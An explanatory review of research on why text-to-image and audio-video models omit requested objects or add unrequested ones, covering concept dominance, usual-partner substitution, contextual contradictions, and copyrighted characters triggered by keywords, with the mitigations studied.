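An earlier version of the paper reports a similar experiment with dogs. Each set contained 120 photographs from ImageNet, ranging from a single breed to ten breeds with 12 photographs each. The new word was "dvddog", and the 50 test prompts included "a dvddog and a cat" and "a dvddog in 3d render". Dominance again declined as the number of breeds grew. In one of the two main examples, only the single-breed model passed the threshold of 36. In the other, the models trained on one, two and four breeds all did. "Dvddog" was a poor choice of word because it contains "dog", but seeing the same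 trend with animals makes it less likely that the castle result depends on something peculiar to buildings.

Neither experiment rules out overfitting as an alternative explanation. With the same amount of training, a model overfits more easily to 120 near-identical pictures than to 120 different ones. Overfitting could damage its ability to draw anything else, which would make it worse at drawing the cat even without a competing dog. Prompting each copy for "a cat" alone would reveal such damage. The experiments also differ from the original training of Stable Diffusion, because they trained the model on one new word for a few thousand steps, whereas it originally learned castles, coasters and everything else together. The earlier version calls the difference in visual diversity "the root cause" of dominance. The experiment supports the weaker claim that uniform training pictures can cause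 dominance, and does not show how much of the failure on real landmarks they explain.

### Rarity, missing combinations and crowded scenes

One rival explanation is that the model's training data contained one concept far more often than the other. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) tests this with two pairs of concepts that never appeared together in its training data, a piano with a submarine and a volcano with twins. The researchers took a diffusion model that had not been exposed to any of these concepts and trained it for 20,000 steps on sets with different proportions. They then generated images from 25 captions per pair. A VLM judge counted an image as a success if it contained both concepts and their relationship matched the caption.

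| Pair | Images of the common concept | Images of the rare concept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Training on five times as many images of both concepts made no clear difference, but removing 99 percent of the piano images nearly tripled the success rate. The number of training steps didn't change, so about half of the training examples in the balanced set showed a submarine, compared with one in a hundred before. The samples are small (all the percentages are multiples of 4, so 16 percent probably means four images out of 25), but the improvement is large and appears in both pairs.

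The paper also includes a toy simulation of how imbalanced training data might cause dominance. The "images" are points on a plane that form two clusters, and a small diffusion model learns to generate points from whichever cluster the user names. When 99 percent of the training points came from one cluster, the points the model generated for the rare cluster shifted toward the common one. With real images, the equivalent would be a prompt for a submarine producing something closer to a piano.

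Frequency and uniformity lead to different predictions about the castle. If frequency determines which object appears, Neuschwanstein should suppress the coaster only if it is more common in the captions, and swapping it for an equally uniform but obscure castle should make the coaster reappear. If uniformity determines it, the obscure castle should suppress the coaster too. Jeong and Lee's fine-tuning experiment shows that uniformity has an effect when the number of images is fixed, and *Imbalance in Balance* shows that frequency also has an effect. Real landmarks may well be both frequent and uniform.

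The problem may be the combination itself. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Yujin Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on computer-rendered scenes so they could control exactly what was in the training data. (Jeong and Lee refers to a different Jeong, Hayeon.) In one task, each scene contained a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colors. The researchers removed some of the 100 color pairs from training but kept every individual color. The more pairs they removed, the worse the models did on the missing ones. A model trained on red spheres and blue cubes in separate scenes could still fail to generate them together.

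The same study suggests that frequency doesn't explain every failure. With enough data, the models learned individual concepts reliably even when some were much more common than others. When data was scarce, adding objects to a scene did more harm than making the concepts unequally frequent. The scenes contain only spheres and cubes, so these results don't carry over directly to castles, but they show that a model can fail to combine two concepts when neither one's pictures are unusually uniform.

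DominanceBench's prompts are LAION captions, so the words "Neuschwanstein Castle" and "coaster" occurred together in the collection at least once. A total lack of examples therefore can't explain the dominance. The pairing may still have been rare among billions of captions, and it would be useful to know whether dominance weakens for names and objects that often appear together, such as Van Gogh and mugs.

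Dutta and colleagues traced the missing dog to a drift toward pictures of one thing, and their account fits well with uniform training images. If all the castle photographs look alike, the model should assign a high probability to a narrow range of pictures. A denoising run that comes near this range is pulled strongly toward it, and few castle pictures outside the range leave room for a coaster. The two explanations then describe one process, in which uniform photographs create the high-probability range and denoising drifts into it.

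Their correction steers away from single-concept pictures, so it should help with prompts like the castle coaster. They didn't test it on DominanceBench, but they did test it on prompts for rare combinations, such as a "banana shaped bottle", for which other methods tended to draw an ordinary banana. On one group of these prompts, the average human rating rose from 0.54 with plain Stable Diffusion XL to 0.62 with the correction. On another group, it fell from 0.63 to 0.61. The gain was larger, from 0.60 to 0.80, on prompts that had three or more concepts but weren't chosen for their rarity. Steering away from a banana helps less when the model has learned little about what a banana-shaped bottle looks like.

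### What attention does from the first step

Jeong and Lee also looked inside the network to see when the dominant concept takes over. They define a focus score for the attention in a layer, averaged over all patches and heads:

$$\text{Focus} = \frac{\max_i a_i - \bar{a}_{\text{others}}}{H(a)/\log_2 N + \epsilon}$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $a_i$ is the attention weight of token $i$. The numerator is the gap between the highest weight and the average of the others. $H(a)$ is the entropy, which is larger when attention is spread more evenly. Dividing it by $\log_2 N$ makes prompts of different lengths comparable. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For four tokens with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the focus score is about 0.21. With weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 0.88.

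The prompts in DominanceBench had higher focus scores at the first denoising step than ordinary prompts in which both concepts appeared, particularly in layers that work on a coarse grid of patches. The token with the highest attention in those layers belonged to the dominant concept in 253 of the 300 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in only 162 on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Attention measured at the first step is stronger evidence than a map taken from a finished picture, where low attention to "frog" may simply result from the frog's absence. At the first step the image is still pure noise, with no castle that could draw attention to the word "castle", so the imbalance has to come from the prompt, the noise or the network's weights.

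But 162 of 300 is only a small majority. A name like "Neuschwanstein Castle" takes up several tokens, while "coaster" may take only one, which gives the dominant concept more chances to hold the peak. The comparison prompts also differ in more than their outcome. Jeong and Lee took them from a list of everyday prompts, using GPT-5 to pick 300 with exactly two concepts. These prompts don't read like product titles and may not contain a famous name, so high focus might partly reflect the presence of a distinctive name, whether or not that name suppresses anything. Successful prompts of the form "landmark plus object" would be a better comparison.

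The focus score is only moderately useful as an early warning. With the best settings for Stable Diffusion 1.4, it flagged 65 percent of the DominanceBench prompts and 25 percent of the ordinary ones. Jeong and Lee chose those settings using the same prompts, so the gap would probably be smaller on new ones.

The picture generated from "The Colosseum Rome Italy Carry-all Pouch" contained only the Colosseum, even though "pouch" started with a lot of attention in layer 7, in the middle of the network. Jeong and Lee therefore tracked both concepts over time. They subtracted the average attention weight of the other tokens from each token's own weight, and recorded how this difference changed from one step to the next. In the first ten of 50 steps, the difference fell quickly for the suppressed word and rose for the dominant one. This matches the finding of Lv and colleagues that the early steps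 determine the layout.

The decline is harder to interpret than the initial peak. From the second step onward, a castle may be forming in the image, which may cause the drop in attention to "pouch". The choice of layers is also a problem. Jeong and Lee tracked the dominant word in layers 8 to 10, but the suppressed word in layer 7 because its attention was highest there at the start. A value picked at its peak has more room to fall than to rise. If attention in layer 7 fell similarly for objects that do appear in the image, the decline would have little to do with dominance.

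Jeong and Lee tested the role of attention more directly by rescaling its weights during the early steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using all 300 prompts with three seeds each. The mean DvD Score was 80.08 without any change. It fell to 77.29 when they raised attention to the suppressed word, to 78.73 when they lowered attention to the dominant word, and to 74.76 when they did both. The score fell as expected in each case, but even the lowest mean was more than twice the threshold.

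Correcting the attention imbalance should have helped much more if the imbalance were the whole cause. But multiplying a neglected word's attention map may be too crude a correction, since it also often failed to restore the object in the Attend-and-Excite tests. A fairer test would adjust the latent, as Attend-and-Excite does, until the attention map for "coaster" has a strong peak somewhere, and then check whether a coaster or more of the castle appears there.

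Changing the words had a larger effect. Jeong and Lee replaced the dominant name with a general term, so that "Van Gogh coaster" became "artist coaster" and the Colosseum became a "landmark". In the earlier version of the paper, this lowered the median score from 64 to 20 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 40 to about 17 on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They use the replacement to check that the method had found the right word, and concede that it isn't a remedy, since someone who asks for Van Gogh doesn't want just any artist. The score can also fall when the pouch is still missing. If the judge still answers questions about the Colosseum, a picture of some other ruin lowers $C_1$ and therefore the score. The number of yes answers for the pouch would be better evidence that it has returned.

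### Turning off attention heads

In both dominance and memorization, a narrow range of training pictures seems to lead to repetitive output. To find out whether the two also work alike inside the network, Jeong and Lee disabled attention heads one at a time and compared the 300 DominanceBench prompts with 500 prompts that earlier work had identified as memorized.

The researchers disabled an attention head by multiplying its scores by 0.00001 before the softmax. This brings all the scores close to zero, so the softmax gives every token nearly the same weight. The head still passes information to the image, but it no longer weights "castle" more heavily than "coaster" or any other word.

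For 77.6 percent of the memorized prompts, there was at least one head whose removal fixed the problem. For the dominance prompts, the share was 45.3 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only 12.0 percent on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Dominance is less common in the later model, but the remaining cases are much harder to fix.

Jeong and Lee conclude that memorization depends on a few specific heads, while dominance is spread over many. The results of removing two or three heads together during the early steps were consistent with this. For memorized prompts, removing more heads mostly turned failures into successes. For dominance prompts, it mostly turned failures into corrupted or incoherent pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and most failures on Stable Diffusion 2.1 remained unchanged. The strength of the intervention made little difference. In 20 test cases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share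 of fixed images stayed between 28 and 29 percent when the scores were multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.00001.

However, the standard for fixing dominance is stricter than the one for fixing memorization. A memorized picture counts as fixed once the new picture is different enough, and almost any disturbance in the right place can achieve that. For a dominance prompt, the judge must also find that the new picture balances the two concepts better. Disturbing the network can stop it from reproducing a memorized image, but can't easily make it draw a coaster. Some of the gap between 77.6 and 45.3 percent may come from this difference in standards.

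Some of the 45.3 percent may also be due to chance. DominanceBench allows a prompt to succeed with up to three of its ten seeds on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Disabling a head early in the run changes denoising somewhat as a new seed would, so with many heads to try, one may happen to produce the coaster. Making small random changes to the latent instead, as many times as there are heads, would show how many prompts recover by chance.

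The boundary between dominance and memorization isn't sharp either. A known sign of memorization is a text-conditional noise prediction with an unusually large magnitude at the first step. In the earlier version of the paper, Jeong and Lee report that this magnitude was largest for memorized prompts, smallest for ordinary prompts, and in between for DominanceBench prompts. They take this to mean that famous landmarks and artists tend to trigger visual patterns memorized from the training data. A model could have nearly memorized the view of Neuschwanstein without copying any one photograph, and that may be enough to keep the coaster out of the image.

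## A tea cup of iced coke: when a usual pairing replaces the requested object

Zhao and colleagues asked Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL for "a tea cup of iced coke", and all three drew the drink in a glass. The prompt doesn't mention a glass, whereas the user did ask for the Neuschwanstein Castle that crowds out the coaster. The researchers call this failure Latent Concept Misalignment. In their description, the prompt names concepts A (the iced coke) and B (the tea cup), but B is replaced by C (the glass), which usually comes with A.

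Competition between words for attention might explain why the tea cup disappears, but not why a glass appears in its place. No word in the prompt refers to a glass, so the glass must come from what the model learned about iced coke.

### Finding pairs that fail

Zhao and colleagues started with 50 pairs of concepts that image models got wrong, which they found by looking through LAION captions and the prompts of Midjourney users. Most of the pairs that fit their definition put something in an unusual container or in front of an unusual background. They showed the examples to the language model GPT-3.5, which came up with 499 more pairs and wrote five prompts for each. Image models made four pictures per prompt, and people checked all 20 pictures for each pair. The number of correct pictures determined the pair's level:

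| Correct pictures out of 20 | Level |
|---|---|
| 16–20 | 1 |
| 11–15 | 2 |
| 6–10 | 3 |
| 1–5 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 |

Of the 499 pairs, 272 (55 percent) were at Level 5, the worst level. Zhao and colleagues excluded 99 of these as ordinary conflicts between two named concepts and kept 173 for their experiments.

They also asked GPT-3.5 for new kinds of pairs, and 70 percent of the results reached Level 5. Another round merged existing patterns, such as drinks in the wrong container and jewelry in the wrong storage, and at least 60 percent of those pairs failed completely. A drink in a jewelry box could fail because the image model's training data included nothing like it, even if no particular object usually replaces the box. The higher rates therefore don't necessarily mean that GPT-3.5 had become better at finding learned associations.

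### Drawing the tea cup first

The remedy, Mixture of Concept Experts (MoCE), is based on how people draw. GPT-3.5 predicts which of the two concepts a person would draw first, here the tea cup. Stable Diffusion XL starts denoising with only the tea cup as its prompt, and the program saves the unfinished image after every step. The program then picks one of the saved images, and the model finishes it using the full prompt.

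If the switch comes too early, the glass may return. If it comes too late, the picture may show a fine tea cup with no coke in it. The program therefore scores the finished picture $M$ for each concept, using CLIPScore, a measure of how well CLIP's vectors for a picture and a text agree:

$$S(M, A) = \max\big(\mathrm{CLIPScore}(M, A),\ \mathrm{CLIPScore}(M, A_{\text{description}})\big)$$

$$D = S(M, A) - S(M, B)$$

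GPT-3.5 writes the description, which is a longer text about the concept. If $D$ is strongly positive, the coke outweighs the cup, so the program resumes from a later saved image, which leaves more steps for the cup alone, and if $D$ is strongly negative, it resumes from an earlier one. This is a binary search, so in a run of 50 steps, the program might switch at step 25, find the cup too strong, try step 12, get a glass again and settle on step 18. It repeats the second phase up to three times, aiming for a difference below 0.6.

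The descriptions are included because CLIPScore has its own weakness. When MoCE produced iced coke in a tea cup, people could plainly see the coke, but CLIPScore and ImageReward both gave the picture a markedly lower score for "iced coke". The scoring models apparently also associate iced coke with a glass. Zhao and colleagues therefore relied on people for the final ratings.

The share of the 173 pairs still at Level 5 was between 41 and 47 percent both with MoCE and with DALL·E 3 alone. A pair needs only one correct picture out of 20 to leave Level 5, so many of the prompts that improved may still fail most of the time. A few pairs reached Level 1 with MoCE.

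Attend-and-Excite made little difference. One plausible reason is that a glass looks enough like a cup that its patches already attend strongly to "cup", which would leave the method with nothing to correct.

Chance could account for some of MoCE's improvement, because the researchers chose these pairs because they had produced no correct pictures. Suppose a prompt works 5 percent of the time. It has a 36 percent chance of producing no correct picture in 20 attempts ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), which would put it at Level 5. On a second set of 20, it would have a 64 percent chance of leaving Level 5 without any remedy. But chance should have helped Attend-and-Excite by a similar amount, and its pictures barely improved, which suggests that most of MoCE's gain is real.

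The best moment to switch to the prompt that includes "iced coke" was usually 20 to 40 percent of the way through the run. The tea cup still appears in the final image, even though the model associates iced coke with glasses. This suggests that the association takes effect early, while the model is still settling the layout. However, MoCE shows only that giving the tea cup an early start is enough to keep it in the image. It doesn't show when an ordinary run replaces the cup with a glass.

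### Did anyone count the glasses?

Zhao and colleagues blame the training images, but they didn't count how many show iced coke in a glass. Two other studies counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images. *DOS* (2025) reports that objects with different typical backgrounds appear in the same caption much less often than objects with similar backgrounds, and image models also have trouble combining objects whose backgrounds differ.

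Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, use a measure that allows for how common each word is by itself, called pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1, c_2) = \log\frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

If one word occurs in 1 in 100 captions and another in 1 in 1,000, we would expect them to appear together by chance in 1 in 100,000. If they actually appear together in only 1 in 1,000,000, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 0.1 and the PMI is about −2.3.

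Qu and Xie used FLUX.1-dev to generate images of 200,000 pairs of concepts, then tested whether CLIP could recognize one of the objects in each image. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5 percent with the highest. FLUX.1-dev may have caused part of this gap, since CLIP can't recognize an object that the image model left out or distorted. A second test avoided this problem by using real photographs with a small picture of another object pasted on, and the gap was still 10 points. CLIP is evidently worse at recognizing an object when it appears with something it is rarely paired with.

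That result is about recognition, and image generators may not have the same weakness. Qu and Xie found that FLUX.1-dev drew realistic images even for pairs with low PMI. If that holds in general, a rare pairing alone isn't enough to make a model replace an object. The other item in the prompt may also need a strong usual partner, as iced coke has in the glass.

Counting words in captions would miss the pairing that Zhao and colleagues propose, because someone who posts a photograph of an iced coke has little reason to mention the glass. A better test would be to count the containers visible in pictures of iced coke, then train copies of a model on image sets with different proportions of tea cups, much as Jeong and Lee varied their castle photographs. The experiment with spheres and cubes showed that removing a combination from the training data does harm, but it did not show that a usual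 partner replaces the requested object.

Newer work on unusual combinations tends to assume this cause. *RADIANCE* (2026) uses the term "prior dominance" for the way a request for a dolphin with thorns drifts toward an ordinary dolphin. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes such failures to a "common knowledge bias" and tries to cancel it during generation. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), Lei, Pu and colleagues improved results on prompts that contradict everyday knowledge by replacing common nouns with descriptions, which is some evidence that the association is attached to particular words.

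### A butterfly in a bee's hive

The usual partner can also be a setting or a mood. In *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (2025, later presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026), Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues asked for a butterfly in a bee's hive and often got a butterfly on a flower. They call this a contextual contradiction, in which the model associates concept A with some C that conflicts with concept B. A butterfly can be in a hive, but the model associates butterflies with flowers, and the flower leaves no place for the hive. In their other examples, the fire associated with dragons conflicts with a prompt for a dragon blowing water, and the happiness associated with Disneyland conflicts with a prompt for crying children there.

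The tea cup example has the same structure, where C is the glass. Huberman and colleagues extend the idea to settings, poses and times of day. This matters for the remedy because a model determines these at different points during generation.

They illustrate the timing with the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday". The model's early predictions of the finished picture already showed night and a moon instead of midday. When they started with a dog and a bird and switched to the wolf and the bat later, the scene stayed in daylight and the animals changed into the requested ones. Starting with a rat in place of the bat worked badly. Rats don't fly, so the early layout had nothing in the air, and the final picture showed a sitting wolf with bat wings.

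Their method, Stage-Aware Prompting, has the language model GPT-4o choose the stand-ins. Its instructions divide the run into stages:

| Denoising steps | What takes shape |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Layout and main colors |
| 3–6 | Shape, size, pose and position |
| 7–10 | Identity and material |
| 11 onward | Fine details |

GPT-4o checks the prompt for a conflict, explains any conflict in a sentence, and writes a sequence of up to three prompts that ends with the original one. If it finds no conflict, it returns the prompt unchanged. For a lion doing a handstand, Huberman and colleagues prompt the image model with a man doing a handstand for steps 1 to 4, a man in a lion costume for steps 5 and 6, and the lion doing a handstand for steps 7 to 50. The model rarely associates this pose with lions, so the earlier prompts fix the pose before the lion is introduced.

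MoCE omits one concept at first, which can leave too little space for it later. When Huberman and colleagues began with an empty desert and added a snowman at step 5, the snowman came out small. Starting with a stand-in of the right size reserves space for the concept.

They tested the method on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.0 with three sets of prompts. Whoops! has 500 prompts that defy common sense, Whoops-Hard is a selection of 100 difficult ones, and ContraBench has 40 new prompts that people checked for contextual contradictions. GPT-4o rated each picture from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the averages by 20:

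| Model | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev with stand-ins | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 with stand-ins | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

The lowest possible score is 20, so the scores are not percentages of correct pictures. The score of 62.1 corresponds to an average rating of 3.1, and GPT-4o was instructed to give a 3 when a picture shows the main subjects but important attributes or actions are missing or wrong. The stand-ins help considerably, but the typical picture for a hard prompt still contains an error.

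FLUX.1-dev's 18-point gain on Whoops-Hard probably overstates the improvement. If the researchers judged difficulty partly by what FLUX.1-dev got wrong, they selected prompts that lowered its starting score. The gains of 8 to 9 points on ContraBench are more reliable. Whoops-Hard also contains prompts that have little to do with learned pairings, such as a Rubik's cube with ten purple squares, which is difficult because it requires counting.

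GPT-4o both wrote the stand-ins and graded the pictures, so its grades might favor its own interpretation of a prompt. In a study with 61 participants, however, people also judged the method's picture more faithful to the prompt than plain FLUX.1-dev's in 81 percent of comparisons, and more faithful than Stable Diffusion 3.0's in 70 percent. On simple prompts without contradictions, the method made almost no difference (93.1 against 93.5).

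Two further tests help to locate when the object is lost. For "a mother duck guards three rubber duckies", the stand-in was a duck with three live ducklings. Using the full prompt from step 1 failed. Keeping the ducklings until step 14 also failed, because the full prompt could then change only fine details. The switch therefore has to come between these two steps. This is better evidence than MoCE alone provides that the wrong partner is established in the first steps and cannot be removed after about a quarter of the run.

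The exact step of each switch matters less than the choice of stand-in. Moving the switches by up to one step left the score on Whoops-Hard at 62.1, and moving them by up to two lowered it to 58.5. Of the failures that Huberman and colleagues analyzed, 63.3 percent came from an unsuitable stand-in and 3.3 percent from bad timing.

The switches come earlier here than in MoCE, typically within the first 8 of 50 steps, compared with 10 to 20 steps if MoCE runs for 50. The two results may still be consistent, because Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev remove noise on different schedules, so the same step number can mean a rough sketch in one and a nearly settled layout in the other.

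### One strong concept or two that clash

Jeong and Lee trace dominance to one concept whose training pictures all look alike. If they are right, the castle should suppress a coaster, a mug and most other things. Contextual contradictions, by contrast, depend on which two concepts are paired. A butterfly causes no problems next to a flower, but it does in a place that rules out flowers.

The uniformity and association accounts probably predict the same wrong picture for "a tea cup of iced coke", because if pictures of iced coke are very uniform, they probably all contain a glass. A better prompt is "a tea cup next to a glass of iced coke". If pictures of iced coke are more alike than pictures of tea cups, which someone would have to measure first, the uniformity account predicts that the cup will still be missing. The association account predicts that the cup will appear, because the prompt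 includes the coke's usual glass and the cup no longer has to replace it.

Any second object can go missing, as the cat and the frog showed, so the experiment needs a comparison. One could replace the iced coke with a drink whose pictures vary more and generate a few dozen images of each prompt. If the cup disappears more often beside the coke, that favors the explanation that pictures of iced coke are too uniform. If it disappears equally often beside both drinks but the model still doesn't draw coke in a tea cup, coke's association with its usual container is the better explanation.

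Some prompts may involve both causes. For example, the dataset of Zhao and colleagues includes a crocodile in front of Neuschwanstein Castle. Pictures of the castle are uniform, and they show Alpine scenery where nobody expects a crocodile. Replacing the crocodile with a horse-drawn carriage would remove the clash but not the uniformity.

### A parrot that should speak

Models that generate video and sound together also tend toward the usual scene. In *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models*, Polaczek, Kraicer and colleagues (2026) prompted one such model, LTX-2, for a silent pirate with a talking parrot on his shoulder. The pirate talked instead, and took on some of the parrot's features. Text, sound and picture exchange information through attention in LTX-2, and the video patches that attended most to the speech were on the pirate, presumably because the speakers in training videos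 are usually human.

To find where the error enters, Polaczek and colleagues changed the attention scores on each connection separately. Correcting only the connections from the text restored the pirate's appearance, but he kept talking. Correcting only the connection between sound and picture made the parrot speak instead, but the pirate still looked partly like a parrot. Both problems disappeared only when they corrected all the connections. They caution that this doesn't establish why the connection between sound and picture is so vulnerable.

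The improvement was also modest by one measure. Over 100 difficult prompts, a VLM judge that also processes audio estimated the probability that only the intended character made the sound at 0.12 before the correction and 0.13 after it. People saw a larger difference. When they had a preference on this question, they chose the fully corrected video over the alternatives 79 percent of the time. *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in which models asked for sounds that break the laws of physics mostly produced plausible sounds instead.

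## Videogame, plumber: when a figure nobody named appears

A text-to-image model given the prompt "a tea cup of iced coke" leaves out the tea cup. Models can also add a figure the prompt doesn't name, as when "videogame, plumber" produces Mario. He et al. measured how often this indirect anchoring happens and studied which words trigger it and how to stop it.

### Fifty characters without their names

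The study covered 50 characters from 18 studios, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. It tested five image models (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF and DALL·E 3) and one video model, VideoFusion. Most of the analysis used Playground v2.5.

Their main measure is a count:

$$\mathrm{DETECT} = \sum_{C} d(C, I_C)$$

Here $I_C$ is the image generated for character $C$, and $d$ is 1 if a VLM judge, GPT-4V, recognizes the character and 0 if it doesn't. The judge matched the majority verdict of six of the researchers on 82.5 percent of 200 images. A consistency score measures whether the picture still has the character's general traits. For Mickey Mouse, it is the probability that a second model outputs "yes" to the question of whether the figure shows a cartoon mouse. The consistency score averaged about 0.75 for prompts with the character's name and 0.33 when the researchers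 replaced three letters of each name at random.

To find trigger words, the researchers had GPT-4 list 50 candidate keywords for each character, then ranked them by two methods. One compares the text encoder's vectors for the keyword and the character's name. The other counts how many documents contain both the keyword and the name, either in LAION's image captions or in one of three text-only collections. As a baseline, they also asked GPT-4 directly for its top keywords.

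On Playground v2.5, prompts with the character's name produced about 60 percent of the characters, and 60-word descriptions without the name produced about 48 percent. The 20 keywords that co-occurred most often with the name in LAION did better than the descriptions, as did the 20 keywords whose vectors were most similar to the name's. Five LAION keywords produced nearly as many characters as a description (19.7 against 21.0, averaged over three runs). A list of 50 keywords produced 29.7, about as many as the name itself (30.3).

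Changing one random letter in each character's name left only 8 of the 50 characters recognizable, perhaps because a misspelled name breaks into different tokens.

These counts use one image per character in each run, so they show how many characters a kind of prompt can trigger, but not how reliably any one character appears across seeds. He et al. report that "videogame, plumber" consistently produces Mario, but that is a single example, and two words may not be enough for most characters.

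### Why the captions are the main suspect

Suppose that 10,000 captions in a collection contain "videogame" and 300 of them (3 percent) belong to pictures of Mario, while 2,000 contain "plumber" and 100 of them (5 percent) belong to Mario. If 90 captions contain both words and 85 of those belong to Mario, his share among them is 94 percent. A model that has learned these captions well should draw Mario when a prompt contains both words, even if neither word suppresses the other.

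The comparison between collections supports this explanation. Keywords ranked using LAION captions usually triggered more characters than keywords ranked using the text-only collections. Ordinary web text also describes Mario as a plumber, but only captions show which words people put next to his picture.

The evidence is still only a correlation. Words that often accompany Mario's name may just describe him well. GPT-4 was also told to give words "very related to" the character, which doesn't exclude "Nintendo" or "Luigi", and ranking by captions would push such words to the top. The keywords with the most similar vectors also beat the descriptions, so the link could come from the text encoder. But if the encoder is CLIP, it was also trained on captions. To settle the question, one could train two copies of a model on the same pictures, deleting "plumber" from Mario's captions for one of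 them.

Removing official pictures of a character from the training data might not stop a model from generating it. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, point out that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content without explicit training on it. A model could, for example, learn a character from photographs of toys and costumes.

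### Removing Mario but keeping the plumber

He and colleagues tested two remedies. One, prompt rewriting, uses GPT-4 to turn the request into a description of a different, more generic character, following instructions modeled on those of DALL·E 3. The rewrite of "Mario" removed the name but added several of the character's defining features, describing a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy mustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

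The second remedy is a negative prompt, a text that tells the model what to avoid. It works through classifier-free guidance. In place of the prediction without a prompt, the sampler uses the prediction for the negative prompt $n$:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z, c) + w\,[\epsilon(z, c) - \epsilon(z, n)]$$

In the earlier example, guidance with $w = 3$ raised a prediction of 0.5 to 1.1. If the prediction is 0.5 for "videogame, plumber" and 0.6 for "Mario", using "Mario" as the negative prompt changes the guided result to $0.5 + 3 \times (0.5 - 0.6) = 0.2$. Guidance now exaggerates the differences between the requested plumber and Mario.

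The main test started from prompts that named the character:

| Prompt | Negative prompt | Characters detected (of 50) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | None | 30.3 | 0.75 |
| Name | Name and 10 keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 |
| Rewritten | None | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten | Name | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Rewritten | Name and 10 keywords | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone left nearly half the characters in place. Failed rewrites contained more of the top five LAION keywords than successful ones (0.67 against 0.39 on average), so the added description may have been part of the problem. The full combination also cut the count from 33.0 to 1.7 on Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 28.3 to 11.3 on VideoFusion.

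He and colleagues took prompts that never named the character and, without rewriting them, added the character's name as a negative prompt. The count of characters that appeared fell from 21.0 to 10.3 for descriptions, with consistency unchanged at 0.78, and from 19.7 to 12.3 for five LAION keywords. This case is harder in practice because the system has to infer which character to exclude. A language model could distinguish descriptions of copyrighted characters from ordinary prompts with 95 percent accuracy, but a full description identifies a character much more clearly than "videogame, plumber" does.

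Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, avoid relying on a single rewrite. Their method rewrites the prompt in several ways, generates an image from each version with a negative prompt, and keeps the image closest on average to the others:

$$y_{\text{generic}} = \arg\min_{y_i} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

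Here, $d$ is the distance between the images' CLIP vectors. For "a mustachioed character", most pictures have little in common with Mario beyond the mustache, so the method discards an image of Mario as an outlier. On the same 50 characters, the method removed almost all that appeared without being named in the prompt.

Selecting the most typical picture can backfire when most of the images already show the character, because that picture is then the one to avoid. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that "Italian plumber" is strongly associated with Mario, so they vary the wording before they select. Their result also fits the caption explanation, in which Mario is the typical picture for certain words.

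### Do newer models still do it?

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts* and *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI* both date from 2024. In the second, a request for a futuristic superhero in a sleek metallic exosuit produced Iron Man. The newest broad test is *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 the researchers ran 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos through 14 models, including FLUX.1-dev, GPT Image 1, Imagen 4 and Nano Banana.

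A VLM judge found a recognizable character, celebrity or logo in about 50 percent of cases when the prompt contained its name, and in 27 to 28 percent when it didn't. These averages count refused requests as zero. With keywords alone, the rate was 47 percent for superheroes, 28 percent for video game characters and 7 percent for celebrities. For video game characters, it reached 41 percent on GPT Image 1 and 51 percent on Imagen 4.

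The judge is a weak point because it was only 67.7 percent accurate on labeled images. Its reported scores imply that it caught about 86 percent of the images that contained the target and wrongly flagged about 48 percent of those that didn't, though some of the images without the target may have contained a different character or logo. It also counted any recognizable property, whether or not the prompt described it.

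The prompts are also deliberate. The keywords for Wonder Woman include a golden lasso, a tiara and Amazonian armor, and few people would write that list without having her in mind. The study therefore shows that a description can still produce a famous character without the name in fairly recent models. It doesn't show how often a short request does so when the user didn't intend it. It also doesn't cover the newer GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2, and there appears to be no published test of indirect anchoring on either.

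### Words with two meanings

A figure can also appear because a word has a second meaning. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) asked DALL·E 2 for a bat flying over a baseball stadium, and 11 of 12 images showed both the animal and a baseball bat. Across 17 such prompts, 80.3 percent of the images showed both meanings of the word.

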